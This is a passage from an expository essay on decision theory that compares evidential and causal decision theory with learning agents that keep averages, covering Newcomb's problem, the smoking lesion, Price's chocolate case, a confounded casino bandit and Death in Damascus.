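Neal reaches a different conclusion about predictors that are almost always right. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. He assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. On this view, the simulation would be conscious, and a participant could not tell whether she was the simulation or the real person.

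If she is the real person, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. With equal probabilities, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, as EDT does. This holds only if the simulated participant cares how much money the real one receives. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if she didn't, but in that case CDT would recommend two-boxing again. He also accepts that uncertainty about who is choosing may mean this is no longer a standard Newcomb problem.

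Randomising can help if the predictor runs several imperfect simulations. With three simulations and a forecast based on the majority, the best policy is to take one box about 99.98% of the time. The real participant then expects eight cents more than if she always took one box, because occasionally taking the second box gains her slightly more on average than she loses from the small risk that two simulations also take it.

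A frequency learner's response to a simulator depends on whether its record includes the simulated trials. Suppose the learner follows a fixed policy and the predictor runs one simulation of it with fresh random numbers. If the learner records only its real trials, two-boxing averages $1,000 more. If it also records the simulated trials, each with the payoff that the real learner went on to receive, one-boxing averages $1,000,000 more among the simulated trials and $499,500 more over the whole record. The $499,500 lead is the same as in the causal calculation.

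### Which trials count as the same situation?

Choosing which trials to combine is an example of the reference-class problem in the philosophy of probability. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, approaches Newcomb's problem through experimental design. In an experiment that varies the action and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. In one that lets the prediction vary with the action, one-boxing has the higher average payoff. Greene says the second experiment measures a correlation rather than a causal effect, and adds that this is unlikely to trouble an evidential theorist.

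Under EDT, an agent conditions on everything she knows, and this also determines which trials are comparable. In a story Neal discusses, a predictor who is right about 99% of contestants asks one of them only whether she studies philosophy. If she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can infer that her opaque box is empty. If she doesn't know how they choose, her own choice may be good evidence about what the others do. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may doubt that she is typical of philosophy students, and the 99% figure may not apply to her.

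A learner that counts frequencies cannot follow this rule very far, because each additional detail leaves it with fewer comparable trials. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million categories, and Neal estimates that a predictor would need to observe hundreds of millions of people to measure them all by counting. A statistical model in which the attributes combine in a simple way could work with far fewer observations. A learner that only keeps averages makes no such assumption, so its designer has to decide in advance which differences between trials to ignore.

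## Common causes: the smoking lesion and the migraine

A pooled record can mislead a learner even when there is no predictor. A hidden condition may influence both people's choices and their outcomes, so that a choice is correlated with an outcome it does not cause. Philosophers often use such medical examples against EDT because intuitions about them are firmer than those about Newcomb's problem.

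### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, some people have a lesion that makes them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In the usual version, smoking itself is harmless. Sjölander calls this a standard example of confounding, in which two variables are correlated because a third factor influences both.

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Among everyone else, 20% smoke and 2% get cancer. Half of smokers then have the lesion, compared with about 6% of non-smokers. As a result, 26% of smokers and 4.8% of non-smokers get cancer, even though smoking causes none of the cancers.

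Suppose someone enjoys smoking, dreads cancer and does not know whether she has the lesion. If she applies these frequencies to herself, her probability of cancer is 26% given that she smokes and 4.8% given that she abstains, so EDT recommends abstaining. Smoking cannot give her the lesion, so CDT uses the overall rate of 11.6% for both options and recommends smoking. Most people find CDT's answer obviously right. *Egan and Agents*, a paper on problem cases for both theories, quotes David Lewis's complaint that EDT endorses a useless policy of "managing the news". Abstaining would make her more optimistic about her health without improving it.

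A frequency learner cannot face exactly this problem, because it needs an outcome it can observe many times. Suppose instead that the lesion causes a bad cough on 50% of days, that people without the lesion cough on 2% of days, and that smoking changes neither rate. A day of smoking has a utility of 1 and a day of coughing has a utility of −10. A learner with the lesion averages −4 on smoking days and −5 on other days. A learner without it averages 0.8 on smoking days and −0.2 on other days.

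With or without the lesion, the learner comes to smoke, as CDT advises. Its lesion status is the same on every trial, so its record contains no correlation between smoking and coughing. The learner with the lesion needs about 200 trials of each action before the gap is twice its standard error.

EDT also recommends smoking to an agent with such a record. After a few weeks of coughing every other day, she would know that she has the lesion, and lighting a cigarette would give her no further evidence about it. In the original problem, she has no personal history of repeated cancer outcomes, so she has to rely on other people's records, in which lesion status varies.

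### Price's chocolate case

A hidden condition can also come and go within one person's record. In the philosopher Huw Price's example from *Agency and probabilistic causality* (1991), doctors have discovered that a pre-migraine state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a headache. The chocolate does not cause the migraine, so a migraine sufferer who loves chocolate has no reason to give it up.

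The story is medically plausible. According to Neurotorium, an online resource on the brain, chocolate eaten before a migraine attack may have triggered it, may have been eaten because of a craving that is an early symptom, or may be unrelated to it. These possibilities are difficult to tell apart.

Suppose the state occurs on 20% of days. The learner eats chocolate on 90% of those days and 10% of other days, and it gets a migraine on 80% of those days and 10% of other days. On average, 1,000 days look like this:

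| Type of day | Days with chocolate | Migraines on those days | Days without chocolate | Migraines on those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-migraine state | 180 | 144 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| No such state | 80 | 8 (10%) | 720 | 72 (10%) |
| All days | 260 | 152 (58.5%) | 740 | 88 (11.9%) |

In each of the first two rows, migraines are equally common with and without chocolate, but over all days they follow 58.5% of chocolate days and only 11.9% of other days. If chocolate has a utility of 1 and a migraine has a utility of −10, the learner averages about −4.8 with chocolate and −1.2 without. It therefore learns to abstain, and EDT would recommend the same to someone who knew only the totals. CDT recommends eating the chocolate, because eating it doesn't change the 24% probability of a migraine.

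### Recording the craving and acting on the tally

The correlation disappears if the learner records its craving. In the simplest case, it craves chocolate on exactly the days when it is in the pre-migraine state. It then averages −7 with chocolate and −8 without on craving days, and 0 with chocolate and −1 without on other days. Chocolate is better by 1 in both cases, so the learner eats it every day. Even if the craving is an imperfect sign of the state, chocolate carries no further information about migraines once the learner takes the craving into account, as long as the state influences eating only through the craving.

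The correlation can also disappear for a learner that ignores its craving, because acting on the averages changes what drives its choices. Suppose that after the 1,000 days in the table it becomes ε-greedy, abstaining on 95% of days and eating chocolate on a random 5%. The random chocolate days are no more likely than other days to coincide with the pre-migraine state, so migraines now follow 24% of each kind of day. The new trials average −1.4 with chocolate and −2.4 without.

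With plain averages, the old trials still count, so chocolate would typically take about 14,000 more days, or 38 years, to overtake abstaining. With a constant step of 0.1, about a dozen random chocolate days would be enough. But each estimate would then fluctuate by about as much as the gap between the two actions, so the learner would keep changing which action it prefers.

The random days serve as experiments because the pre-migraine state, unlike a predictor, does not respond to the learner's intentions. The results of eating chocolate on those days therefore show what would happen if the learner ate it regularly.

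But the exceptions have to be random. Suppose the learner normally abstains but falls back into its old habits on a tenth of days, so that it eats chocolate on 9% of pre-migraine days and 1% of others. Migraines still follow 58.5% of its chocolate days, compared with 23% of the rest. Eating chocolate has an average payoff of −4.8, and abstaining −2.3. More trials of this kind never correct the mistake, because craving still causes the few exceptions the learner could learn from. It therefore gives up most of its chocolate for no benefit.

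### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT make a similar argument about agents who reason instead of counting frequencies. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates it with someone whose little finger tickles exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once she knows whether her finger tickles, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing. An urge to smoke could play the same role in the smoking problem.

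Such a convenient signal may not exist. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, which is her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a "metatickle". Eells assumed that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only by influencing her beliefs and desires, and that she believes this herself. Let C be the common cause, A the action and T a full description of her beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the assumption as

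P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).

Given T, the cause makes no difference to the probability of the action. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so the action also makes no difference to the probability of the cause:

P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not A).

In the smoking problem, only C connects smoking with cancer. So once the agent knows T, her probability of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, and EDT recommends smoking. The first two rows of the chocolate table show the same result in frequencies, with the craving in place of T. Khan notes that Eells also had to rule out a common cause that works by changing the agent's decision rule.

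Richard Jeffrey defended a version that does not mention common causes. An agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. Jeffrey thought that by then she knows almost as much about the state of the world as she will after acting, so the act adds no evidence.

Price's defence depends on the agent's reason for abstaining. Many people who abstain from chocolate don't crave it, so the low migraine rate among abstainers may not apply to someone who craves it and abstains only to avoid evidence of a coming migraine. As *Egan and Agents* explains, Price holds that she cannot know the rate for people who abstain for this reason, so she should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate. A frequency learner can measure that rate. When it abstains because of its averages, it gets a migraine on 24% of days, not 11.9%.

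Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, says that an agent who abstains in such cases has made a mistaken probabilistic inference, not a mistaken decision. On this view EDT is sound, but the agent has used a probability that doesn't apply to her.

*Egan and Agents* favors amending EDT so that an agent who knows her choice does not affect a hidden condition gives that condition the same probability under every option. In the paper's example, a migraine has a utility of −100 and chocolate a utility of 1. The probability of the pre-migraine state is 0.9 given eating and 0.2 given abstaining, so ordinary EDT values eating at −89 and abstaining at −20. If the agent uses the average of the two probabilities, 0.55, for both options, the values become −54 and −55, and she eats the chocolate. The amendment gives the intuitive answer, but it requires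 causal knowledge, which a table of averages does not contain.

### Objections and Huttegger's reply

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are before they act. The learner that keeps giving in to its cravings resembles such a person, because its lapses do not come from the rule it is trying to follow.

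Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is also demanding, because its users must weigh all the relevant causal relationships. Sjölander's model of the smoking lesion gives this defence some support. If the lesion affects neither people's decision theory nor their beliefs, it can influence smoking only in a population that includes people who follow neither EDT nor CDT. The correlation then comes from people who decide differently from the agent consulting the statistics.

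Brian Skyrms raised a problem that remains even if the agent knows her own beliefs and desires. He modelled someone deliberating about Newcomb's problem who keeps shifting towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential expected utility. Following Eells and Jeffrey, he assumed that the correlation between her choice and the box's contents fades as she becomes certain what she will do. While she is undecided, the correlation is strong, so she shifts towards one-boxing. As she approaches certainty, it becomes too weak to outweigh the extra $1,000, so she never fully settles on one-boxing.

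Let p be her probability of taking one box, and suppose, as a made-up example, that the probability of a full box is 3.2 × p × (1 − p) higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. This gap is 0.8 when p is one half, and it vanishes when p is 0 or 1. One-boxing looks better as long as the gap exceeds 0.001, so she gets stuck when she is about 99.97% sure of one-boxing. She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure of it.

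Huttegger asks why a rational person would stop thinking just because two options look equally good, when her choice is still correlated with the box's contents and she could learn more by reflecting further. In his model, the probabilities of a full box given each choice keep converging as she deliberates. Suppose the gap between them starts at 0.8 and each round of reflection halves it. She leans towards one-boxing for nine rounds. After the tenth, the gap is about 0.0008, which is small enough that two-boxing looks better, and from then on she approaches certainty that she will take both boxes.

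This answers Skyrms, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that reflection removes the correlation. Huttegger accepts that reflection sometimes will not do so. His example is an agent who believes the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. He says such an agent does not regard herself as acting with "integrity", by which he means choosing based only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses.

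### Why Newcomb's problem is harder for the defence

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accuracy for each choice stays the same whatever the agent learns about herself. If that accuracy is 90%, the probability that the box is full remains 0.8 higher if she one-boxes than if she two-boxes, however long she reflects. A predictor could achieve this by modelling her whole train of thought, including any late change of mind. If she switched to two-boxing in the tenth round of deliberation, a predictor that had modelled all ten rounds would have left the box empty. The forum post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* similarly argues that abstaining from smoking just to avoid cancer is neither good nor bad news, but that this reasoning does not justify two-boxing or defecting against a copy of oneself, because one's reasons for choosing make no difference in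 those cases.

Self-knowledge also has to remove much more of the correlation in Newcomb's problem than in the chocolate case. With the figures used for chocolate, EDT recommends eating it if the migraine rates for the two options are less than 10 percentage points apart. With the dollar payoffs, EDT recommends two-boxing only if the probabilities of a full box differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An agent with a rough idea of her cravings may meet the first condition, but a predictor who knows her very slightly better than she knows herself can keep her from meeting the second.

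One can test whether a correlation would survive a change in how people decide. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone follow a particular decision theory. In the smoking problem, the policy would not change who has the lesion, and CDT would do at least as well as EDT if people's beliefs were accurate. In Newcomb's problem, the policy might change the forecasts. If EDT leads people to take one box and CDT leads them to take both, EDT earns more whenever imposing it instead of CDT raises the probability that the opaque box is full by more than 0.001. Price similarly asks whether people randomly assigned to EDT would end up richer.

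A frequency learner undergoes a change of this kind when it starts choosing by its averages instead of its cravings. In the chocolate case, the correlation then disappears from new trials. If a predictor foresees the learner's actions, the correlation persists, because the predictor foresees choices based on averages just as well as any others.

### A casino that exploits inclinations

The craving for chocolate helped the learner discover that the same action was better every day. An inclination can also reveal which action is better on a particular occasion. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl studied this in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), using a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing how often each one pays.

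Their imaginary casino has two machines. It has found that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking, though the gamblers do not realise this. The machines can detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the payout rates so that the machine a gambler is inclined to play is always the worse one:

| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
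|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

All four situations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, but the inspectors test the machines by assigning players to them at random, which gives a win rate of exactly 30% on each. The casino passes the inspection even though its customers normally win at half the legal minimum rate. A gambler who always played the machine she was not inclined to play would win 45% of the time.

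Bareinboim and colleagues tried several standard learning algorithms on these machines, including ε-greedy, and none chose the better machine more often than a coin toss would. The algorithms choose without using the player's inclination, so both machines pay the same 30% on average. Watching ordinary gamblers would not help, because both machines pay them 15% on average.

The remedy is to stop the player just before she acts, note which machine she was about to play, and only then choose a machine. The learner keeps a separate average payout for each combination of intended machine and machine played, so it can compare whether a player about to use machine 1 would win more by going ahead or by switching. Bareinboim and colleagues call this rule the regret decision criterion.

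They tested it with Thompson sampling, an algorithm that chooses each option about as often as it judges that option likely to be the best. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 trials each. The standard algorithm won about 150 fewer times per run than a player who knew about the drunkenness and the lights, consistent with winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. Recording the inclination reduced the gap to about 11 wins. A third version also started with the win rates of ordinary gamblers, which reduced the gap to about one. Those rates already show how often a player wins by following her inclination, so the algorithm mainly had to learn how often she would win by going against it.

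In a second set of simulations, ordinary gamblers won more often on machine 1 (40% against 15%), but players assigned at random won slightly more often on machine 2 (37.5% against 35%). An evidential theorist who knew only the ordinary gamblers' results would play machine 1, and a causal theorist who knew only the random-assignment results would play machine 2. Both could do better by taking into account which machine they were inclined to play. Players inclined towards machine 1 would win 60% of the time on machine 2, and players inclined towards machine 2 would win 30% of the time on machine 1, for an overall rate of 45%. The standard algorithm lost about 84 wins per run, compared with 13 when it recorded the inclination and 5 when it also used the ordinary gamblers' results.

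Sjölander's version of CDT relies on averages for a whole population, though CDT in general need not, and it gives everyone with accurate beliefs the same advice. He therefore proposes a "personal decision theory", under which each agent should choose the action that would give her the most utility. If smoking benefits some people and harms others, the advice can be for some to smoke and others to abstain. The casino's players are in a similar position, and their inclinations give them some of the personal information needed for such advice.

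Going against an inclination works because the casino responds only to what produces the inclination. If the casino could predict the player's final choice and always set the machine she was going to use to pay 15%, all four averages would approach 15%, and recording her inclination would not help her.

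## Death in Damascus

If a casino always made the machine a gambler chose the bad one, she would wish she had picked the other, whichever she played. The best-known problem of this kind in decision theory comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death's appointment book listed Aleppo. The book is based on highly accurate predictions made weeks in advance, and a person dies only if it lists the city where he will be.

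Suppose the man knows all this and has to choose a city. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there and Damascus would be safer. If he then decides to stay in Damascus, the same reasoning favours Aleppo.

In the original problem the two cities are equally good. Bell and colleagues also use an asymmetric version, in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays something:

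| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 5 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Neither action dominates the other. Let q be the agent's probability that Death is in Aleppo. CDT values going to Aleppo at 10 − 5q and staying in Damascus at 10q, so it recommends Aleppo when q is below 2/3 and Damascus when q is above 2/3. But q depends on what the agent expects to do. As she becomes more confident that she will go to Aleppo, q rises past 2/3 and CDT switches to recommending Damascus.

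Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, argues that this is not a defect in CDT. The theory's advice is based on the agent's current beliefs, so if deliberating changes them, she should consult the theory again. Under plausible assumptions, she eventually finds both options equally good. With the payoffs above, she is then two-thirds sure that Death is in Aleppo.

### When Death foresees the journey

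If Death always foresees the action the learner takes, choosing Aleppo always yields 5 and choosing Damascus always yields 0. After one trial of each action, the learner's averages are correct, and it goes to Aleppo from then on except when it explores. EDT also recommends Aleppo, since the payoffs conditional on the two actions are 5 and 0.

Aleppo has the higher average payoff even when the predictor is weak. If the forecast is right with probability x for either action, the average is 10 − 5x for Aleppo and 10 − 10x for Damascus, a difference of 5x. At 90% accuracy the averages are 5.5 and 1.

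A causal theorist who has deliberated until q is 2/3 values both cities at 6.67. If she then used a random device to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and Death foresaw the result, she would average only 3.33. But CDT does not tell her to use such a device. Schwarz notes that Skyrms's model of deliberation specifies how confident she should be of each option at the end, but does not say that a chance process must then determine her choice.

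Huttegger's model of reflection is less successful in Death in Damascus than in Newcomb's problem, where it leads an evidential theorist to take both boxes. Khan shows that this result holds no matter how reflection weakens the correlation between act and state. In Death in Damascus, the result depends on exactly how the correlation weakens, and reconciling EDT with CDT requires more questionable assumptions.

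An example from Ahmed, discussed in the post *Dicing with death*, separates the two theories more clearly. For a small fee, the agent can let a coin choose the city, and Death cannot predict how the coin will land. In the original version, where meeting Death has utility 0 in either city, using the coin reduces her chance of dying from almost 1 to 1/2. CDT still seems to rule out paying. The coin's causal expected utility is the average of the two cities' minus the fee, so it is always lower than that of at least one city.

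A frequency learner would pay to use the coin if it treated tossing it as a third action. With the asymmetric payoffs, suppose Death visits each city on half of the days when the learner uses the coin. The learner then averages 6.25 on those days before the fee, compared with 5 for going straight to Aleppo, so it accepts any fee below 1.25, as EDT recommends.

Some versions of the problem rule this out. Armendt describes one by the philosopher Paul Weirich, in which Death would know that the man had randomised and would find him wherever he was. This resembles Nozick's rule that the opaque box is empty for anyone who randomises. Tossing the coin would then yield 2.5 on average, and the learner would go to Aleppo.

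### When Death knows only the probabilities

Now suppose Death is a policy-tracking predictor. Let p be the probability that the learner goes to Aleppo. Death goes there with probability p too, independently of the learner's draw, so the action values are:

- Aleppo: 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p
- Damascus: 10p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p

The average reward of the policy is

p × (10 − 5p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p − 15p².

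| Probability of Aleppo (p) | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 9 | 5.85 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The two actions have equal value only when the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p = 2/3. A policy that always picks one city is not ratifiable, because the other city would have a higher payoff. The only ratifiable policy is therefore p = 2/3. It is also the best policy, since the expected payoff, 20p − 15p², is highest there. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the only ratifiable policy earns 5, while the best policy earns 10.

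The difference comes from how the predictor responds to a small change in p. At a ratifiable mixture, both cities are worth the same, so choosing one slightly more often has no direct effect on the learner's average payoff. But raising p also sends Death to Aleppo more often, which lowers the learner's payoff by 5 on days when it is in Aleppo and raises it by 10 on days when it is in Damascus. At p = 2/3, the learner is in Aleppo twice as often, so these losses and gains cancel. In Newcomb's problem, raising the probability of one-boxing fills the box more often, which increases the payoff whichever action the learner draws.

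This agreement between the ratifiable policy and the best one depends on the payoffs. In Khan's version, fleeing to Aleppo reduces the reward by 1, so staying yields 10 or 0 and fleeing yields 9 or −1. If Death knew only the agent's probabilities, the ratifiable policy would be to flee with probability 0.45, and the best policy would be to flee with probability 0.475. Their average rewards would differ only slightly, at 4.50 and 4.51.

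The two policies also separate if Death sometimes foresees the draw. Suppose he does so with probability λ and otherwise knows only the policy. With the payoffs of 5 and 10, the results are:

| Chance of foreseeing the draw (λ) | Ratifiable p | Its average reward | Best p | Its average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 6.00 | 0.71 | 6.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 5.33 | 0.78 | 5.44 |
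| 0.5 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.83 | 5.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 1 | 5.00 |

When λ is at least 1/2, the only ratifiable policy is to always go to Aleppo, and this is again the best policy when λ is at least 2/3.

A learner that settles on the mixture at λ = 0 behaves consistently with both evidential and causal decision theory. An evidential theorist choosing a policy would pick p = 2/3 because it has the highest expected reward. A causal theorist who is two-thirds sure that Death is in Aleppo values all policies equally, so she could pick p = 2/3 too. If either theorist already knows that her policy has p = 2/3, she is indifferent between the cities.

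### Softmax learners and the speed of cooling

A softmax learner can settle on the mixture because its mistakes correct themselves. If it goes to Aleppo too often, so does Death, and the value of Aleppo falls while that of Damascus rises. At a constant temperature of 5, the learner's policy is in equilibrium when it chooses Aleppo about 57% of the time. This share rises to about 63% at a temperature of 1 and 66% at 0.1, approaching two-thirds as the temperature falls.

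Bell and colleagues tested this by simulation. They chose the asymmetric payoffs because a softmax learner at a very high temperature picks both cities equally often whatever it has learned, which would look like success in the symmetric problem. They set the temperature at step n to 1/n^α, so a larger α meant faster cooling. After 5,000 steps, the temperature had fallen to about 0.08 with α = 0.3 and 0.014 with α = 0.5.

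They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of α at intervals of 0.025, and 510,000 for each value at intervals of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as a success if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. This test is indirect but sensible, because the estimate should be near 6.67 if the learner has settled on the mixture and near 5 if it almost always goes to Aleppo.

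The learners converged reliably when cooling was slow enough. The curve of success rates has a kink at α = 0.5, which Bell and colleagues say appears reliably and is not an artefact. This may be because the random error in an average of n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a learner whose temperature falls faster than that becomes sensitive to differences that are mostly noise. At a temperature of 0.01, for example, a lead of 0.1 for Aleppo reduces the probability of choosing Damascus to about 1 in 22,000. Early bad luck in Damascus could then keep the learner in Aleppo for the rest of the run.

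### Why an ε-greedy learner keeps switching

By Theorem 2, a learner that keeps exploring can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which here means going to Aleppo with probability 2/3. An ε-greedy learner always gives one city a high probability and the other a low one, so it never follows that policy, however accurate its averages become. Its policy therefore cannot converge.

Suppose the learner explores on 5% of trials and Death knows its exact probabilities. While the learner favours Aleppo, going there yields 5.25 on average, and its random stays in Damascus yield 9.5. While it favours Damascus, staying there yields only 0.5. The learner therefore keeps switching, as it can in Newcomb's problem. In the long run, it favours Damascus on about 4.5% of trials, making roughly one deliberate stay for each random one, and averages about 5.26 per trial.

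If exploration fades to zero, the share of trips to Aleppo approaches 100% and the average reward approaches 5, even though the learner never stops switching. By Theorems 7 to 9, the shares can have no other limit if exploration is spread evenly over time. The learner therefore ends up with almost the same record as if Death had always predicted its trip, and misses the extra 1.67 per trial it would have earned by being unpredictable.

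In the symmetric version, an ε-greedy learner follows the wrong policy even though, in the long run, it visits each city on half of its trials, just as the best policy does. On any given day the learner favours one city, and Death knows which. With 5% exploration, the learner averages 0.95 per trial, whereas tossing a fair coin every day would earn 5.

Armendt describes a similar contrast in the theory of deliberation. In Death in Damascus, an agent who revises her probabilities continuously reaches the balance point without oscillating, whereas one who revises them in separate steps may swing back and forth. Making the steps smaller over time can still guarantee that the second agent converges.

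### Mixtures that learners cannot reach

Slow cooling does not always make a learner converge to a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action example, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. Near that mixture, any action the learner takes slightly more often also yields a slightly higher reward, so the learner takes it more often still and moves away from the mixture. They prove (Theorem 6) that certain learners almost surely never converge in this problem, including softmax learners whose temperature falls to zero slowly enough for exploration to continue forever. The theorem requires the same step size for every action at a given time, so it does not directly cover learners that use plain averages, where the step size depends on how often the learner has tried each action.

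A more natural example is loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and its opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, which makes each move worth (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3. This is also the worst policy available. Always playing rock would draw every time and earn 0, but it is not ratifiable because paper would then win.

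Small departures from the even mixture tend to grow. Suppose the learner plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each:

- Rock is worth 0.3 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.7.
- Paper is worth 0.4 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.6.
- Scissors is worth 0.3 − 10 × 0.4 = −3.7.

When the learner plays rock too often, paper becomes the best move, but rock is also better than the average of the three. The learner therefore drifts towards paper without being pushed back from rock, and the same thing then happens with paper and scissors. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, going to Aleppo too often makes Aleppo less attractive.

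If a loss were worth −1 instead of −10, the value of rock would equal the average in this example. Bell and colleagues report that some learners learn to play each move with equal probability in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy.

Bell and colleagues simulated the loss-averse game with learners that kept plain averages. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner that explored on 1% of trials, the learner moved from one favourite action to another, and each cycle took longer than the last. One would expect this with plain averages, because a longer record takes more new trials to overturn. They also ran five softmax learners with a temperature of 1/log t at step t, and these runs also suggested that the policy does not converge.

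Theorem 2 implies that the ε-greedy learner's policy cannot converge in this game, because the learner never plays the even mixture. Bell and colleagues only conjecture that its long-run shares of rock, paper and scissors also fail to converge, and that slow-cooling softmax learners never settle on a policy. Ten runs of finite length cannot rule out eventual convergence. The conjectures are plausible, however, because fictitious play, a related method in game theory, can also fail to converge. In fictitious play, each player responds to the past frequencies of the other's moves. Lloyd Shapley gave an example of non-convergence in 1964, although convergence is guaranteed in two-player zero-sum games and in nearly all games where each player has two actions.

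A learner that cycles forever never settles on a choice that could be compared with the recommendations of EDT and CDT. Death in Damascus does have a stable answer, but an agent that keeps averages may agree with EDT, settle on a ratifiable mixture or keep switching between cities, depending on what Death can foresee and how the agent turns its averages into choices.

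## Learners that score whole policies

The learners in the earlier cases credit each reward to an action, so they never measure how well a policy does as a whole. A learner could measure this directly. Suppose it has eleven policies to choose from, whose probability p of taking one box runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Before each trial it picks one of these policies. It then draws an action from that policy and uses the reward to update the policy's average.

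### Averages for policies

Suppose the boxes hold payoffs of 10 and 5, and the predictor reads the policy the learner has just picked. The average reward for each policy then approaches its expected reward, 5 + 5p, where p is the policy's probability of taking one box. This is highest at p = 1, so the learner comes to take one box. Oesterheld's 2018 proof that the law of effect leads to EDT applies to this learner, with policies in place of actions.

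The learner can also find the better policy quickly. Always taking one box yields 10 on every trial and always taking both yields 5, so one trial of each is enough to rank them. With the dollar payoffs, those trials pay $1,000,000 and $1,000. A learner that averages by action would need millions of trials to detect the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing, and would then lose money by acting on it.

As before, 5 + 5p is the expected utility that EDT assigns to choosing policy p. CDT also recommends p = 1 here, because the learner picks its policy before the predictor reads it. The two theories would disagree if the predictor filled the box first, based on a correct forecast of which policy the learner would pick. The averages would be the same, so the learner would still take one box, as EDT recommends.

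What counts as a policy depends on what the predictor can read. Suppose the learner has only two policies, "always one box" and "always both", and picks "always one box" on a share r of trials. If the predictor knows r but not the pick on a given trial, it fills the box with probability r whichever policy the learner picks, so "always both" averages 5 more. Scoring these two policies is then no different from scoring the two actions.

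The opposite can happen with an ε-greedy learner. If the predictor can read which action the learner intends but cannot foresee its random departures from that intention, the intention works as a policy. In the earlier record of 20,000 trials, crediting payoffs to intentions instead of actions gives an average of $1,000,050 for intending to take one box and $950 for intending to take both. An ε-greedy learner that starts out intending to take both boxes never discovers this difference, because it never intends to take only one.

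### What a training rule measures

Many learning methods adjust p itself, a little at a time, in whichever direction appears to raise the average reward, rather than choosing from a list of policies. To do this, they must estimate the slope, which is how fast the average reward rises as p rises. In the policy-tracking problem, the true slope is +5 at every p.

REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient method, estimates the slope from single trials. It multiplies the reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with p. That rate is 1/p for taking one box and −1/(1 − p) for taking both. At p = 0.5 the multipliers are 2 and −2, and four outcomes are equally likely:

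| Action | Opaque box | Reward | Estimate of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| One box | Full | 10 | 20 |
| Both boxes | Empty | 5 | −10 |
| Both boxes | Full | 15 | −30 |

The four estimates average −5, so REINFORCE lowers p when it should raise it. The same happens at every other p strictly between 0 and 1:

p × (1/p) × 10p − (1 − p) × [1/(1 − p)] × (5 + 10p) = 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5.

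To see where the error comes from, write the average reward as p × q(one) + (1 − p) × q(both), where q(one) and q(both) are the two action values. Both depend on p, so the slope has two parts:

[q(one) − q(both)] + [p × q′(one) + (1 − p) × q′(both)] = −5 + 10 = 5,

where q′ is the rate at which an action value changes with p. REINFORCE estimates only the first bracket. The second is the effect of the predictor's response, which fills the box more often as p rises. In an ordinary environment the action values don't depend on the policy, so the second bracket is zero and REINFORCE is correct. Here it drives p towards zero and the reward towards 5. Subtracting a constant from every reward, a common way to reduce noise, would not help, because the multipliers average zero and the estimate would still be −5.

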